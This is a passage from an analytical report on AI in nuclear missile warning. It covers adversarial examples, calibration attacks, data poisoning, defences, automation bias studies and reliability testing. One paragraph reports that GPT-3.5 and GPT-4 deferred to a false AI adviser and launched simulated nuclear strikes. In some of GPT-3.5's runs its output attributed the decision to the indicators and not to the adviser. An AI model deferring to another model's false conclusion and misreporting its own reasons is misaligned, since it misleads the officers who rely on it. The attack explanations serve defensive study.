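| Count and rate of change | 0% | 0% | 24.5% |
| Count, rate of change and three rod positions | 0% | 94% | 24.5% |

The first rule caught every flagged point when the attacker faked only the count, but none once the attacker also faked the rate of change to match. In the last case, the rules still worked because the attacker had not faked the signal that shows whether each control rod is moving. Had the attacker faked that too, all three rules would presumably have detected nothing. A consistency check needs at least one signal that the attacker hasn't faked, and the people running the check have to know which one that is likely to be.

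Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of attacks in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, using data from the Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop (METL), an Argonne National Laboratory facility that reproduces the conditions of a sodium-cooled reactor without radioactive material. They copied a month of recordings from 214 sensors and setpoints, altered the copies in 15 ways, each at five strengths, and ran four detection methods on the altered copies.

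The measure of success was the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen stretch of attacked data a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen stretch of normal data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The average over all 300 tests was 0.656. The best method, which looks for sudden changes in the statistics of a signal, averaged 0.785, and the worst averaged 0.580.

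The study's abstract gives a range of 0.592 to 0.739 for the different attacks, and calls the attack with the highest figure, on many sensors at several sites, the most detectable. But the results section reports 0.812 for false temperature spikes and 0.903 for readings that break the laws of thermodynamics. The hardest attack to detect, at 0.592, slowly reduced the precision of the readings and added noise, so it looked like ordinary ageing. An attack's strength made a meaningful difference to detection in only about half of the scenarios that the team analysed, and in two of those the stronger versions were harder to detect.

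One advantage of these methods for missile warning is that a detector trained only on normal data needs no examples of an attack. But like any check for unfamiliar data, it would probably flag a genuine attack too, and a crew could not tell from the flag whether the missiles were real or an enemy had faked the data.

Some defences test a sensor actively. Dahm and colleagues describe watermarking, in which operators add small, secret variations to a process and look for their effects in the readings. A recording of old data won't contain the right variations. In a reactor, watermarking makes control slightly worse. A radar can similarly vary its own pulses unpredictably, but an infrared satellite only receives, so it has no signal to vary.

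### Why a small change can flip a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has adjusted so that a model misreads it. The object may look unchanged to a person, and all the readings may be plausible. Tamburrini gives examples from research on image classifiers, which have mistaken school buses for ostriches and a model turtle for a rifle. In one experiment, researchers changed the lighting on a real stop sign in a way people could hardly see, and an AI system classified it as a 30 mph speed limit sign.

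This happens because many tiny effects can add up. A simple classifier might take 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, multiply each by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and add the results to compare "missile" with "cloud". If cloud is ahead by 1 point, softmax turns that lead into 73% confidence.

Random noise that changes every pixel by 0.02 typically moves the total by only about 0.02 points, because most of the changes cancel out. If every change instead has the same sign as its pixel's weight, none of them cancel. The total then moves by

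10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 points

The missile score is now 1 point ahead, which gives 73% confidence, although no pixel has changed by more than 2% of the brightness range. Real networks are more complicated, but a ReLU network behaves like this classifier within each of its regions.

The effect grows with the number of inputs. Coordinated changes have 100 times the effect of random ones across 10,000 pixels, but only about seven times the effect across 50 inputs. The Space Force's false-track filter uses dozens of features for each track, so it is probably less vulnerable than a model that takes whole images as input. An attacker would also have to control what a satellite sees from 36,000 kilometres away, which is much harder than lighting a road sign. An enemy who had broken into the data link could edit the input directly, but could then also insert a whole false track. Adversarial examples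 are therefore probably a smaller danger to missile warning than their prominence in AI research suggests. They matter more for models that analysts use on photographs and other files from outside sources.

### Attacking the confidence score

An attacker can also change a model's confidence scores without changing its answers. In Emde and colleagues' experiments, an attack that altered each pixel by less than 1% of its range raised a standard image classifier's expected calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%. The classifier's answers stayed exactly the same, so monitoring its accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack.

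Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, found the same weakness in several types of network. On German traffic signs, one network kept its accuracy of 97% while its calibration error rose from about 2% to 42%. The most damaging version made wrong answers look certain and right answers look doubtful. The theoretical limit for this is

highest possible calibration error = 1 − accuracy ÷ number of classes

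A detector with three classes and 90% accuracy could therefore reach an error of 70% without changing a single answer.

These attacks are also harder to detect. On one set of images, a standard detection program had an AUC of 1.00 against an ordinary attack and 0.72 against the version that targeted confidence. In some other tests, though, mostly on traffic signs, detection remained nearly perfect.

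Lowering a score generally took less effort than raising it. If that also held for missile tracks, a filter that hides low-scoring tracks would make it easier for an attacker to conceal a real missile than to fake one, which is another reason to keep those tracks visible. The automated workflows that the Defense Innovation Unit has asked for would be vulnerable to both, because an attacker could trigger or prevent a program's response by moving the score across a fixed limit, even without changing the class.

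One of Obadinma and colleagues' own defences raises low confidence scores. It assumes that a good classifier is usually right and that attacks do most harm by making it look unsure. It was among the strongest defences they tested, but in missile warning, where nearly all possible events are false, it could make a false alarm look more certain.

### Adversarial training and certificates

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. A program creates attacked versions of the training examples, and the network learns to give the right answer for those too. In Emde and colleagues' main comparison, the worst attack of the same size raised calibration error to 13.5% in an adversarially trained network, compared with 47.2% in an ordinary one. But that network's error was already 9% with no attack. On a smaller set of images, the adversarially trained network had an error of 20.7% with no attack,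 higher than the ordinary network's 18.8% under the worst attack. A warning system may never be attacked, so a defence that makes its everyday scores less reliable could do more harm than good.

Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee. Instead of classifying an image once, a program makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, and lets the network classify them all. The most common answer wins. A small change to the original image barely affects the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. If p is the share of copies that receive the winning answer, and all the others go to one rival class, the answer cannot change within a distance of

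certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which gives 2.33 for p = 99% and 0 for p = 50%. The program uses a cautious estimate of p because it can test only a limited number of copies. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99% of the copies are classified as cloud. The certified radius is then about 1.16. In an image of 10,000 pixels, an attacker could change every pixel by about 1% of the brightness range, in any pattern, without changing the classification. More noise gives a larger radius if the majority stays as clear, but it can also hide a faint plume, so engineers have to trade protection against sensitivity.

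Earlier researchers had extended the guarantee to confidence scores by calculating how far each score could move within the radius. Emde and colleagues used those limits to estimate the worst calibration error an attacker could cause across a whole set of images. *CalCErt* (2026) does something similar for medical images without retraining the model. It combines measured calibration with an estimate of how fast confidence can change as the image changes, and reports usable limits for 220 combinations of task, model and type of disturbance. This is encouraging for buyers who cannot retrain a supplier's model, but the limits still apply only to small changes to the image.

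### Why a certificate does not cover a decoy

A convincing decoy makes a large change to the scene. If it brightened 100 of the 10,000 pixels by half the brightness range, the distance from the original image would be 5, which is more than four times the certified radius in the example, so the certificate would not apply.

Making the radius larger would not solve the problem either, because a certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. Suppose a decoy looks so much like a missile that the program classifies 99% of the noisy copies as a missile. The program would then issue a certificate for the wrong answer. The certificate would be valid, because no small change to the image could alter the answer, and an officer might take it as extra reason to believe that answer.

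### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Tests can make a defence look better than it is if the attacker doesn't know about it. Dahm and colleagues assume an attacker with no knowledge of the AI system. Blakely and colleagues fixed their attacks in advance, so none responded to the detector. A government that had spent years studying a warning system would be a much harder opponent, and the reactor figures probably overstate how well these methods would work against one.

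Emde and colleagues' results show that an attacker can adapt to a network trained to protect its answers by targeting its confidence scores instead. Obadinma and colleagues also attacked a pair of networks with different designs, whose outputs they averaged. An attack built for one network raised its calibration error to 57% when that network was used alone, but raised the pair's error only from 3% to 9%. Combining different models therefore helped a good deal. However, the attack was not designed to account for the second network, and Obadinma and colleagues leave attacks designed to work on several models to future research.

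A certificate from randomised smoothing covers every possible small change within its radius, so its guarantee holds there whatever the attacker knows. Trained defences and anomaly detectors apply to a wider range of attacks, but a buyer can rely on their test results only for the attacks tested.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means corrupting a model's training data or its learning process. Tamburrini argues that vulnerability to poisoning and to adversarial examples is inherent in today's deep learning, so no patch can remove it. Obadinma and colleagues describe a 2023 attack in which altered training data made a model highly confident about a chosen unfamiliar input. Such an attack would undermine one of the main defences against hallucination, distrusting a model when its input looks unfamiliar.

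An outsider would find it hard to reach military satellite recordings, but could still interfere with a detection system through contractors, simulation programs or ready-made models. Roschewitz and colleagues found that models built on large, already trained networks had better-calibrated scores, but such networks learn from vast collections of images that nobody has checked one by one. An agency that used one would get better calibration but know less about what the model had learned.

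Engineers can limit the risk by recording where every example came from, restricting who can change a label, and testing the finished model on recordings that the training team never handled. They can also train a second model on data from a different source and check where the two disagree. None of these measures would reveal a flaw that appears only on inputs the testers never tried.

### Deepfakes as part of the warning picture

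Officials who receive an ambiguous warning will look for other signs of war, and Dumbacher worries that deepfakes will supply them. Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, reports that synthetic faces, voices and full-body performances improved in 2025 far beyond what many experts had expected.

It is less clear how much a fake could influence nuclear decisions. In a passage reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), Lin claims that synthetic content often has more impact on early assessments and crisis briefings than traditional intelligence. According to Drollette, the three scenarios in Lin's essay are hypothetical, so the claim is better read as a warning than as a finding. A deepfake by itself is also weak evidence of a missile attack. Like a false intelligence report, it would mainly change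 how likely officers already thought an attack was when the next alarm came.

People who make fakes adapt to the software that detects them, as opponents do with any other classifier. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, argues for institutional safeguards instead of digital ones. In a nuclear crisis, the obvious one is a direct line to the other government, since a call to a known number can establish whether a speech was real, though not whether the other side is lying. Public alerts need similar preparation. NTI's *Deep Fakes and Dead Hands* recommends that social media companies include nuclear scenarios in their crisis plans, and cites Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018.

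### Satellites, radars and the software that combines them

Deceiving the whole sensor network from outside would be extremely hard. A false missile would have to produce the right heat for the right number of minutes, in view of satellites at different angles. Minutes later, radars would have to detect a solid object where the infrared track predicted it. An object that passed all these checks would be very nearly a missile, and the closest historical case, in 1995, was in fact a large research rocket.

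The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended in 2021 that AI should help to combine data from several sensors, to confirm what one sensor reports and remove false detections. Comparing sensors in this way is a strong defence against decoys and against tampering with any one sensor, but it does not protect the software that combines the data. If an enemy corrupts that software or the data fed into it, the sensors can appear to agree when they do not. NTI points out that any AI system also gives attackers a new route for a cyberattack, though AI may help defenders find intruders too.

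Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, uses the alarm of November 1979 to argue that the danger is real. He says an AI combining all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the simulated attack for a real one. A realistic simulation contains the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so only someone who could look beyond those data would recognise it as false.

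Lin's conclusion depends on where the AI gets its data. A model fed only by NORAD's corrupted computers would very probably have treated the false data as real. A model that also received the sensor data sent directly to other command posts could have detected the contradiction, as the officers did. The incident is therefore a stronger argument against fusion that receives all its data through one channel than against fusion in general.

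Engineers can act on this without solving the problem of adversarial examples. They can authenticate each sensor's data before any software combines them, and send the original readings to the crew by a route that bypasses the fusion model. They can also keep open sources out of the calculation of whether missiles are in the air. The Defense Innovation Unit's prototype would search for connections between sensor feeds and intelligence reports, which is useful for analysts who have time to check those connections. In a warning system, the same design would let a planted report make a doubtful track look better supported when no sensor had recorded anything new.

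## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Sending the original sensor readings to a crew by a separate route helps only if someone looks at them and is willing to overrule the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, makes that less likely. It can lead an officer to act on a false report of a launch, or to miss a real missile because the software raised no alert. The main experiments measure only the first kind of error, so they are little help in judging a filter that hides tracks.

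### What a crew can check

How much officers can check depends on the type of warning. In November 1979 they needed only about a minute to recognize that a display of more than 200 missiles was false, because separate sensor data showed none. A 99% score on a single infrared track is much harder to test, because radar can't detect the missile yet and the crew can't follow how the model reached the score. In a minute or two, the crew can look at the raw track, compare it with the view from another satellite and consider whether a launch from that place makes sense.

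In a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, doubted that people could catch an AI's mistakes. He thought officers would probably have too little time to verify its conclusions independently, and might well not challenge a system that reported a nuclear launch.

An officer's check works like a second detector, and automation bias makes it less independent of the first. In the earlier illustration, a single detector gave about 100 false alarms in a million days, and an alarm was real about 1% of the time. Suppose officers confirm 95% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms. Ten false alarms are then passed up the chain of command, and a confirmed alarm is real about 9% of the time. If trust in the machine leads officers to confirm 60% of false alarms, 60 are passed up and a confirmed alarm is real about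 1.5% of the time. If officers confirm every alarm, that share stays at about 1% and the check only adds delay.

### A simulated crisis with a false adviser

The experiment closest to Petrov's situation comes from an undergraduate thesis, summarised in *AI-nuclear integration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The student was still considering whether to seek publication, so the study had probably not been peer reviewed.

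The 113 participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. An indicator might show nothing abnormal, or it might show a sudden near-silence in communications, which could mean that North Korea had switched to secure channels before an attack.

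Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though the researcher controlled what it showed. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group's AI was roughly right every time, while the other group's AI rated one plainly low-risk crisis as very high risk. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but both groups' AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

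| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis | Number of people implied |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI with a clean record | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The last column, calculated from the percentages and the total of 113, shows how few people the result depends on. The difference between the first two groups is statistically significant, but with groups this small the true gap could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points. People whose AI had a clean record also gave higher estimates of the danger themselves, so they apparently believed the AI and were not just obeying it.

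It can be reasonable to trust an adviser that has been right four times out of four. But this one used only the 25 indicators that participants could read, so it had no hidden evidence to justify its alarm. A real system might use thousands of measurements, so officers would have better reason to think it had evidence they lacked, and less chance of finding out if it was wrong.

The participants were not warning officers. Their average age was 27, 68% reported no relevant expertise and 9% had a military affiliation. According to the thesis, real officers might do better because they would take more care with lives at stake, or worse because they would be under more stress and might have trusted the system for years. No group had a human adviser, so it is unclear whether people would have followed a respected colleague just as readily. The AI also recommended a nuclear strike, which goes well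 beyond reporting a launch. The result is therefore better evidence that a clean record can make people discount what they read than of how often a NORAD crew would do so.

### Why a little knowledge of AI may increase trust

A much larger study supports part of this. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants learned to recognise the aircraft from features such as tail shape, and practised five times. They then made ten identifications, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most of them, an AI or a human analyst gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

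Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answer 23% of the time. The estimated rate of switching to the AI's answer was 20% for people who scored lowest on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and use, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those who scored highest. Horowitz and Kahn think people with no background in AI distrust it, while people with a little overestimate how well they understand it.

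These percentages measure reliance on the AI rather than mistakes, because switching was right when the AI was correct. Participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely better than chance. Those who got every practice answer right switched less often than those who got none right. Automation bias therefore depends partly on how well people can do the job without the machine, a skill warning crews train for.

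### Cadets and serving soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to verify the answer, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. In the subset of those rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

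Cadets also paid attention to how reliable the adviser was said to be. They switched 8.5% of the time when the instructions described it as extensively tested, and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The comparable group from the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of rounds and the public in 45%, and concludes that distrust of AI was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful because the figures appear to include rounds in which people had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, so they had nothing to change. The paper counts 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the 524 expected if it included every easy round with AI advice.

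The lower error rate is more convincing, since it remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores and background in AI. But the cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, and the study did not randomly assign people to military training. Training may explain the difference, or West Point may attract people who are harder to sway. Cadets are also students who have not worked with a machine that has been right for years.

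Serving personnel may even trust the machine too little. *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. They were strongly averse to the AI's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This is the best evidence against the assumption that soldiers simply do what the computer recommends.

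It may not carry over to missile warning, though. Rejecting a recommended target normally keeps a soldier from killing someone by mistake, but an officer who rejects a warning of attack risks leaving the country unprepared, so caution could push that officer towards believing the machine.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions, a setting closer to the nuclear case. The officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight conditions. The survey measured which systems officers said they would trust, but it did not test whether they would notice an error.

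### When the machine is nearly always right

Operators have very little reason to check a reliable system. Suppose a filter misclassifies one event in 10,000. The Space Force tracks 6,500 possible missile events each month, so the filter would make about eight mistakes a year. An officer who spent one minute checking each decision would work for about 167 hours per mistake found. On most shifts, officers would find no mistakes, and they would learn that checking was a waste of time.

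Research on simpler automated aids fits this account. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Improving a model can therefore reduce its errors while increasing the share that people miss.

People who rarely do a task without help may also lose the skill to do it. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop worried that crews who depended on AI might panic if it failed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that a government that fully trusted its warning algorithms might cut the number of watch officers, leaving fewer people to notice a mistake.

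People who see constant false alarms learn to distrust the machine rather than rely on it. At 1,200 false tracks for each real one, an officer who dismissed every track would be right 99.9% of the time. If a filter removed 80% of the false tracks, an officer who dismissed all the remaining tracks would still be right 99.6% of the time. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI models that look for software flaws, cites earlier automation research showing that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid altogether.

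A missile-warning crew could develop two habits with the same filtering software. The tracks it discards are nearly always false, so the crew would stop checking them. The tracks it passes on are mostly false too, so the crew would come to expect false alarms. Officers see about five real launches a month, which should keep them familiar with what a missile looks like, but because none of those launches is an attack, they also learn to expect that the next one won't be either.

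Air defence has produced deadly examples of both problems. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice had favoured the automatic settings. In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

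### Judging first, with the raw data in view

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But in the aircraft experiments, where participants gave their own answer first, some still abandoned a correct answer when the AI's was different.

Missile-warning crews would probably have time for this in peacetime, since 6,500 events a month is about nine an hour. To save time in an emergency, one officer could judge the raw track while another worked with the model's score, and then they could compare conclusions. The judgment of the officer who hadn't seen the score would be closer to an independent check. In a war, there might be too many tracks for this to work.

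People cannot check a score without seeing the raw data beside it, but the North Korean experiment suggests that seeing the data is not enough. All 25 indicators were on the screen, and nearly a third of the people with the reliable AI still launched. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels for data and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work.

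Explanations of an AI's answers have mixed effects. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced aversion to the AI and led to more thoughtful evaluation. An explanation that "the plume matches known missiles" would be hard to test in a minute. A display showing that two satellites gave different positions for the object would give the crew something to check at a glance.

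The wording and colour of an alert also affect how people react. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same activity, but the second implies an intention that the sensors may not have recorded.

### Labelling machine-made intelligence

Readers of an intelligence report may not know that a machine wrote or researched it, as happened with the report on the Chinese ship. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight. Analysts can then spread a false sense of understanding when they share their work.

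Shanahan's proposed disclosure rule is one response. A 2024 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center recommends amending the US intelligence community's analytic standards to account for AI tools. There is a strong case for disclosure even if it doesn't change how readers behave, because an investigator who finds one false claim needs to know which other reports came from the same tool.

The evidence that a simple "made with AI" label would make readers more careful is weak. In the cadet study, people were told whether advice came from an AI or a human analyst, which is much the same as a label. Cadets followed AI and human advice almost equally often, and so did the comparable group from the public. Information about how thoroughly the adviser had been tested did change the cadets' behaviour.

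A useful label would therefore state what the AI did, which sources it used and whether a person had opened them. It would also need to stay attached to each claim, because a label that appears only on a report's cover is lost when someone copies a paragraph into a briefing. No public experiment appears to have tested such labels on working intelligence analysts.

### Planted errors in training

In the North Korean experiment, seeing the AI fail once beforehand almost eliminated the effect of its false warning. People who had seen it fail launched about as often as people with no AI. Training crews with deliberate AI errors is therefore promising, and it is fairly cheap.

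But the AI had failed only minutes before the test, and the effect may fade over months of accurate alerts. The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate remaining bias. More importantly, the final crisis tested only a false alarm, so the study cannot show whether people who had seen the AI fail would also reject a correct warning. Planted errors might replace automation bias with undue distrust. A training programme would need to include convincing simulations of real attacks as well as false alarms, and score crews on both.

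Deliberate errors should be inserted only in a simulator. Inserting them into the live warning system would keep officers more alert, but it could cause a false alarm, as happened in November 1979 when a test attack reached the live display.

Some evidence also supports general training in AI. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadet results suggest training against automation bias "could be effective". His earlier study with Kahn suggests that the training must go well beyond an introduction, since people with a moderate background in AI relied on AI most. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and military air defence, and recommends changing the design of systems and the procedures around them as well as the training.

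### More time, and who gets it

Hardly any of this research isolates the effect of time. In the nine-country study, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to adopt the AI's answer in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so either change could explain the result. The North Korean experiment gave everyone the same time limit.

There are still good reasons to expect more time to help. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement and slower deliberation, and argues that speed favours intuition. Extra time would help most if it allowed new evidence to arrive. Five more minutes with the same infrared track may only make a crew more anxious, but waiting until any missile would have risen above the radar's horizon might settle whether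 the attack is real.

This complicates the argument that AI will give leaders more time. In the earlier example, the president's two extra minutes come from the three that NORAD's crew had to catch an error, so the president would have longer to think about a warning that had been checked less thoroughly.

### Could AI correct a human misreading?

Supporters of AI can reply that people make terrible mistakes without it. The Vincennes crew would have done better to trust the ship's computer. Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, cites the Cuban missile crisis as a case where misperception and rigid assumptions brought nuclear powers close to catastrophe. Some participants in the Federation's workshop thought AI might offset such biases by presenting a more balanced analysis of the facts. A system may also work better than people believe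 for a time, and refusing to use it then causes avoidable errors.

This is a good argument against treating human judgement as the safe default. It is strongest when the machine supplies a fact that people have overlooked, such as a launch notice for a research rocket. It is weaker when the machine estimates whether another government intends to attack, because there are no real attacks to train it on.

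An AI challenger can also defer to another machine. The North Korean study tested two language models on its crises, running each model ten times in each condition. Without the false adviser, neither model launched in the final crisis. With the adviser that had a clean record, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its output didn't mention the adviser and described the indicators themselves as dangerous. Both models are very old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiment illustrates why a challenger should work from the original data and not from another model's conclusion.

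The safest way to use AI to challenge a crew's judgement is probably to have the crew record that judgement first, then have the AI list specific evidence against it that officers can check. Commanders would also have to decide in advance what happens if the two still disagree. Always siding with one would make the other's assessment pointless. The existing practice of waiting for radar to confirm a warning would avoid this problem, but it takes minutes that a president planning to launch on warning may not have.

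## Can reliability be shown before a system is used?

Commanders who must decide in advance whether to believe the detector or the crew need to know how often the detector is wrong. Serious false alarms should be so rare that measuring their rate by observation would take many decades. Mathematical proof is quicker and can rule out certain mistakes, but it cannot establish that the detector will recognise an attack.

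### Eighty-two years without a false alarm

Suppose a government wants to show that a detector gives a false alarm on fewer than 1 day in 10,000, the rate in the earlier illustration. Its engineers switch the detector on and wait. If the true rate is p, the chance of n days in a row without a false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want a detector that falls short of the standard to have less than a 5% chance of passing, so they need

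(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 days

or about 82 years. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. A single false alarm would lengthen the test to about 130 years. Even a detector ten times better than the standard would have about a one-in-four chance of giving a false alarm before the 82 years were up.

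The last column of the table assumes one attack in a million days and a detector that catches 99% of attacks.

| False alarms on fewer than | Alarm-free days needed | Years | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 100 | 300 | 0.8 | 0.01% |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 | 0.1% |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 30,000 | 82 | 1% |
| 1 day in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 8,200 | 50% |

So a detector that passed the 82-year test could still be wrong 99 times out of 100 when it reported an attack.

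The problem is older than modern AI. Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, described it for ordinary programs in aircraft, reactors and similar machines in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. On average, it would run for more than a million years before failing. Testing ten copies at once would still take about 114,000 years.

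Butler and Finelli also examined a common shortcut, in which programmers fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. At that rate of improvement, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a lower standard or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment, and they found neither option "very appealing".

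Less demanding claims are possible. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

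Even a modest result could be useful in missile warning. In 1979 and 1980, possible attacks led to a threat assessment conference about once every 137 days. A new system could show in 411 days that it causes such conferences less often. The current rate is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether this would improve on today's system.

### Ways to shorten the test

Engineers can gather evidence about hardware breakdowns faster by running many copies at once. Ten radars of the same design break down independently, so running them for one year gives ten radar-years of evidence. But ten copies of a neural network watching the same sky receive the same data and make the same mistakes, so they give only one year of evidence. Dividing the sky into ten regions doesn't help either. Engineers would collect ten region-days of evidence every day, but a false alarm in any region is a false alarm for the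 whole system, so each region's false-alarm rate would have to be ten times lower.

Recordings can supply extra days of test data, and a computer can replay them quickly. At 6,500 possible missile events a month, 30,000 days contain about 6.4 million events. A detector that took a tenth of a second per event would process them all in about a week. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can establish very high reliability this way for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and testers need a tenth of a second for each, checking the billion-mission standard takes about 16 months. They add that testers must also check whether each answer was right, which often takes much longer than running the program.

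The supply of recordings is the harder limit. Satellites have watched for missiles for much less than 82 years, and they have used several generations of sensors. A replay test assumes that future skies will resemble recorded ones, that a new sensor would have registered the same events, and that the engineers kept the test recordings out of the training data. It also assumes that the archive is complete. If older software discarded weak signals before they were stored, the test cannot show how the new detector would classify them. Replaying sensor recordings also would not have exposed the computer faults of 1979 and 1980, which arose later in the warning system.

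A simulator can generate any number of test days, but the results apply only to the conditions it simulates. Suppose it omits a kind of cloud reflection that occurs on 1 day in 1,000 and always triggers a false alarm. The detector could pass 30,000 simulated days without an error and still, in real use, give false alarms at ten times the permitted rate of 1 per 10,000 days.

Any change to the detector may also invalidate earlier test results. Andrew Fishberg makes this point about self-driving cars in a chapter of *On The Horizon* (Horschig, 2025), a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He puts the risk of death at about one in a million for each hour of human driving. Showing that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer would take about a billion hours, and any modification would restart the test.

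Using two independent sensors appears to reduce the testing time from 82 years to ten months. Engineers could test a satellite detector and a radar detector for 300 days and show that each gives false alarms on fewer than 1 day in 100. If their errors were independent, both would give false alarms on the same day fewer than once in 10,000 days.

However, the engineers would have to know that the errors are independent, and checking this by counting joint false alarms would again take 82 years. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Errors in satellites and radars are more likely to be independent than errors in programs written to the same specification, but not where the satellite and radar data pass through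 shared software.

### Measuring missed attacks

Engineers can't measure what share of real attacks a detector would catch, because there are no attacks to test it on, but they can measure what share of launches it catches. At about five real launches a month, they would need five years without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, and 50 years to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. If the trial of the Space Force's filter contained only about 83 real tracks, its perfect record is consistent with missing up to 3.6% of real launches.

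All these figures are for peacetime launches. The rule of three assumes that future cases come from the same population as the tested ones, but an attacker would have good reason to violate that assumption by choosing the time, place and type of missile that make detection hardest.

### How a verifier checks every input at once

Formal verification is a way to prove that a neural network has a given property without waiting to see how it performs in use. The property consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must then meet. A program called a verifier searches for a proof that the property holds for every allowed input, or for a counterexample. If it runs out of time before finding either, we still don't know whether the property holds.

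A toy detector shows the method. Its inputs, a and b, are the brightness of a hot spot in two successive frames, on a scale from 0 to 1. It reports a launch when this score is above zero:

launch score = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) − 0.3

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the detector reports a launch when the brightness changes by more than 0.3. A recorded gas flare measures 0.5 in both frames. Its score is −0.3, so the detector correctly reports no launch. The goal is to prove that this answer stays the same if noise shifts either reading by up to 0.1.

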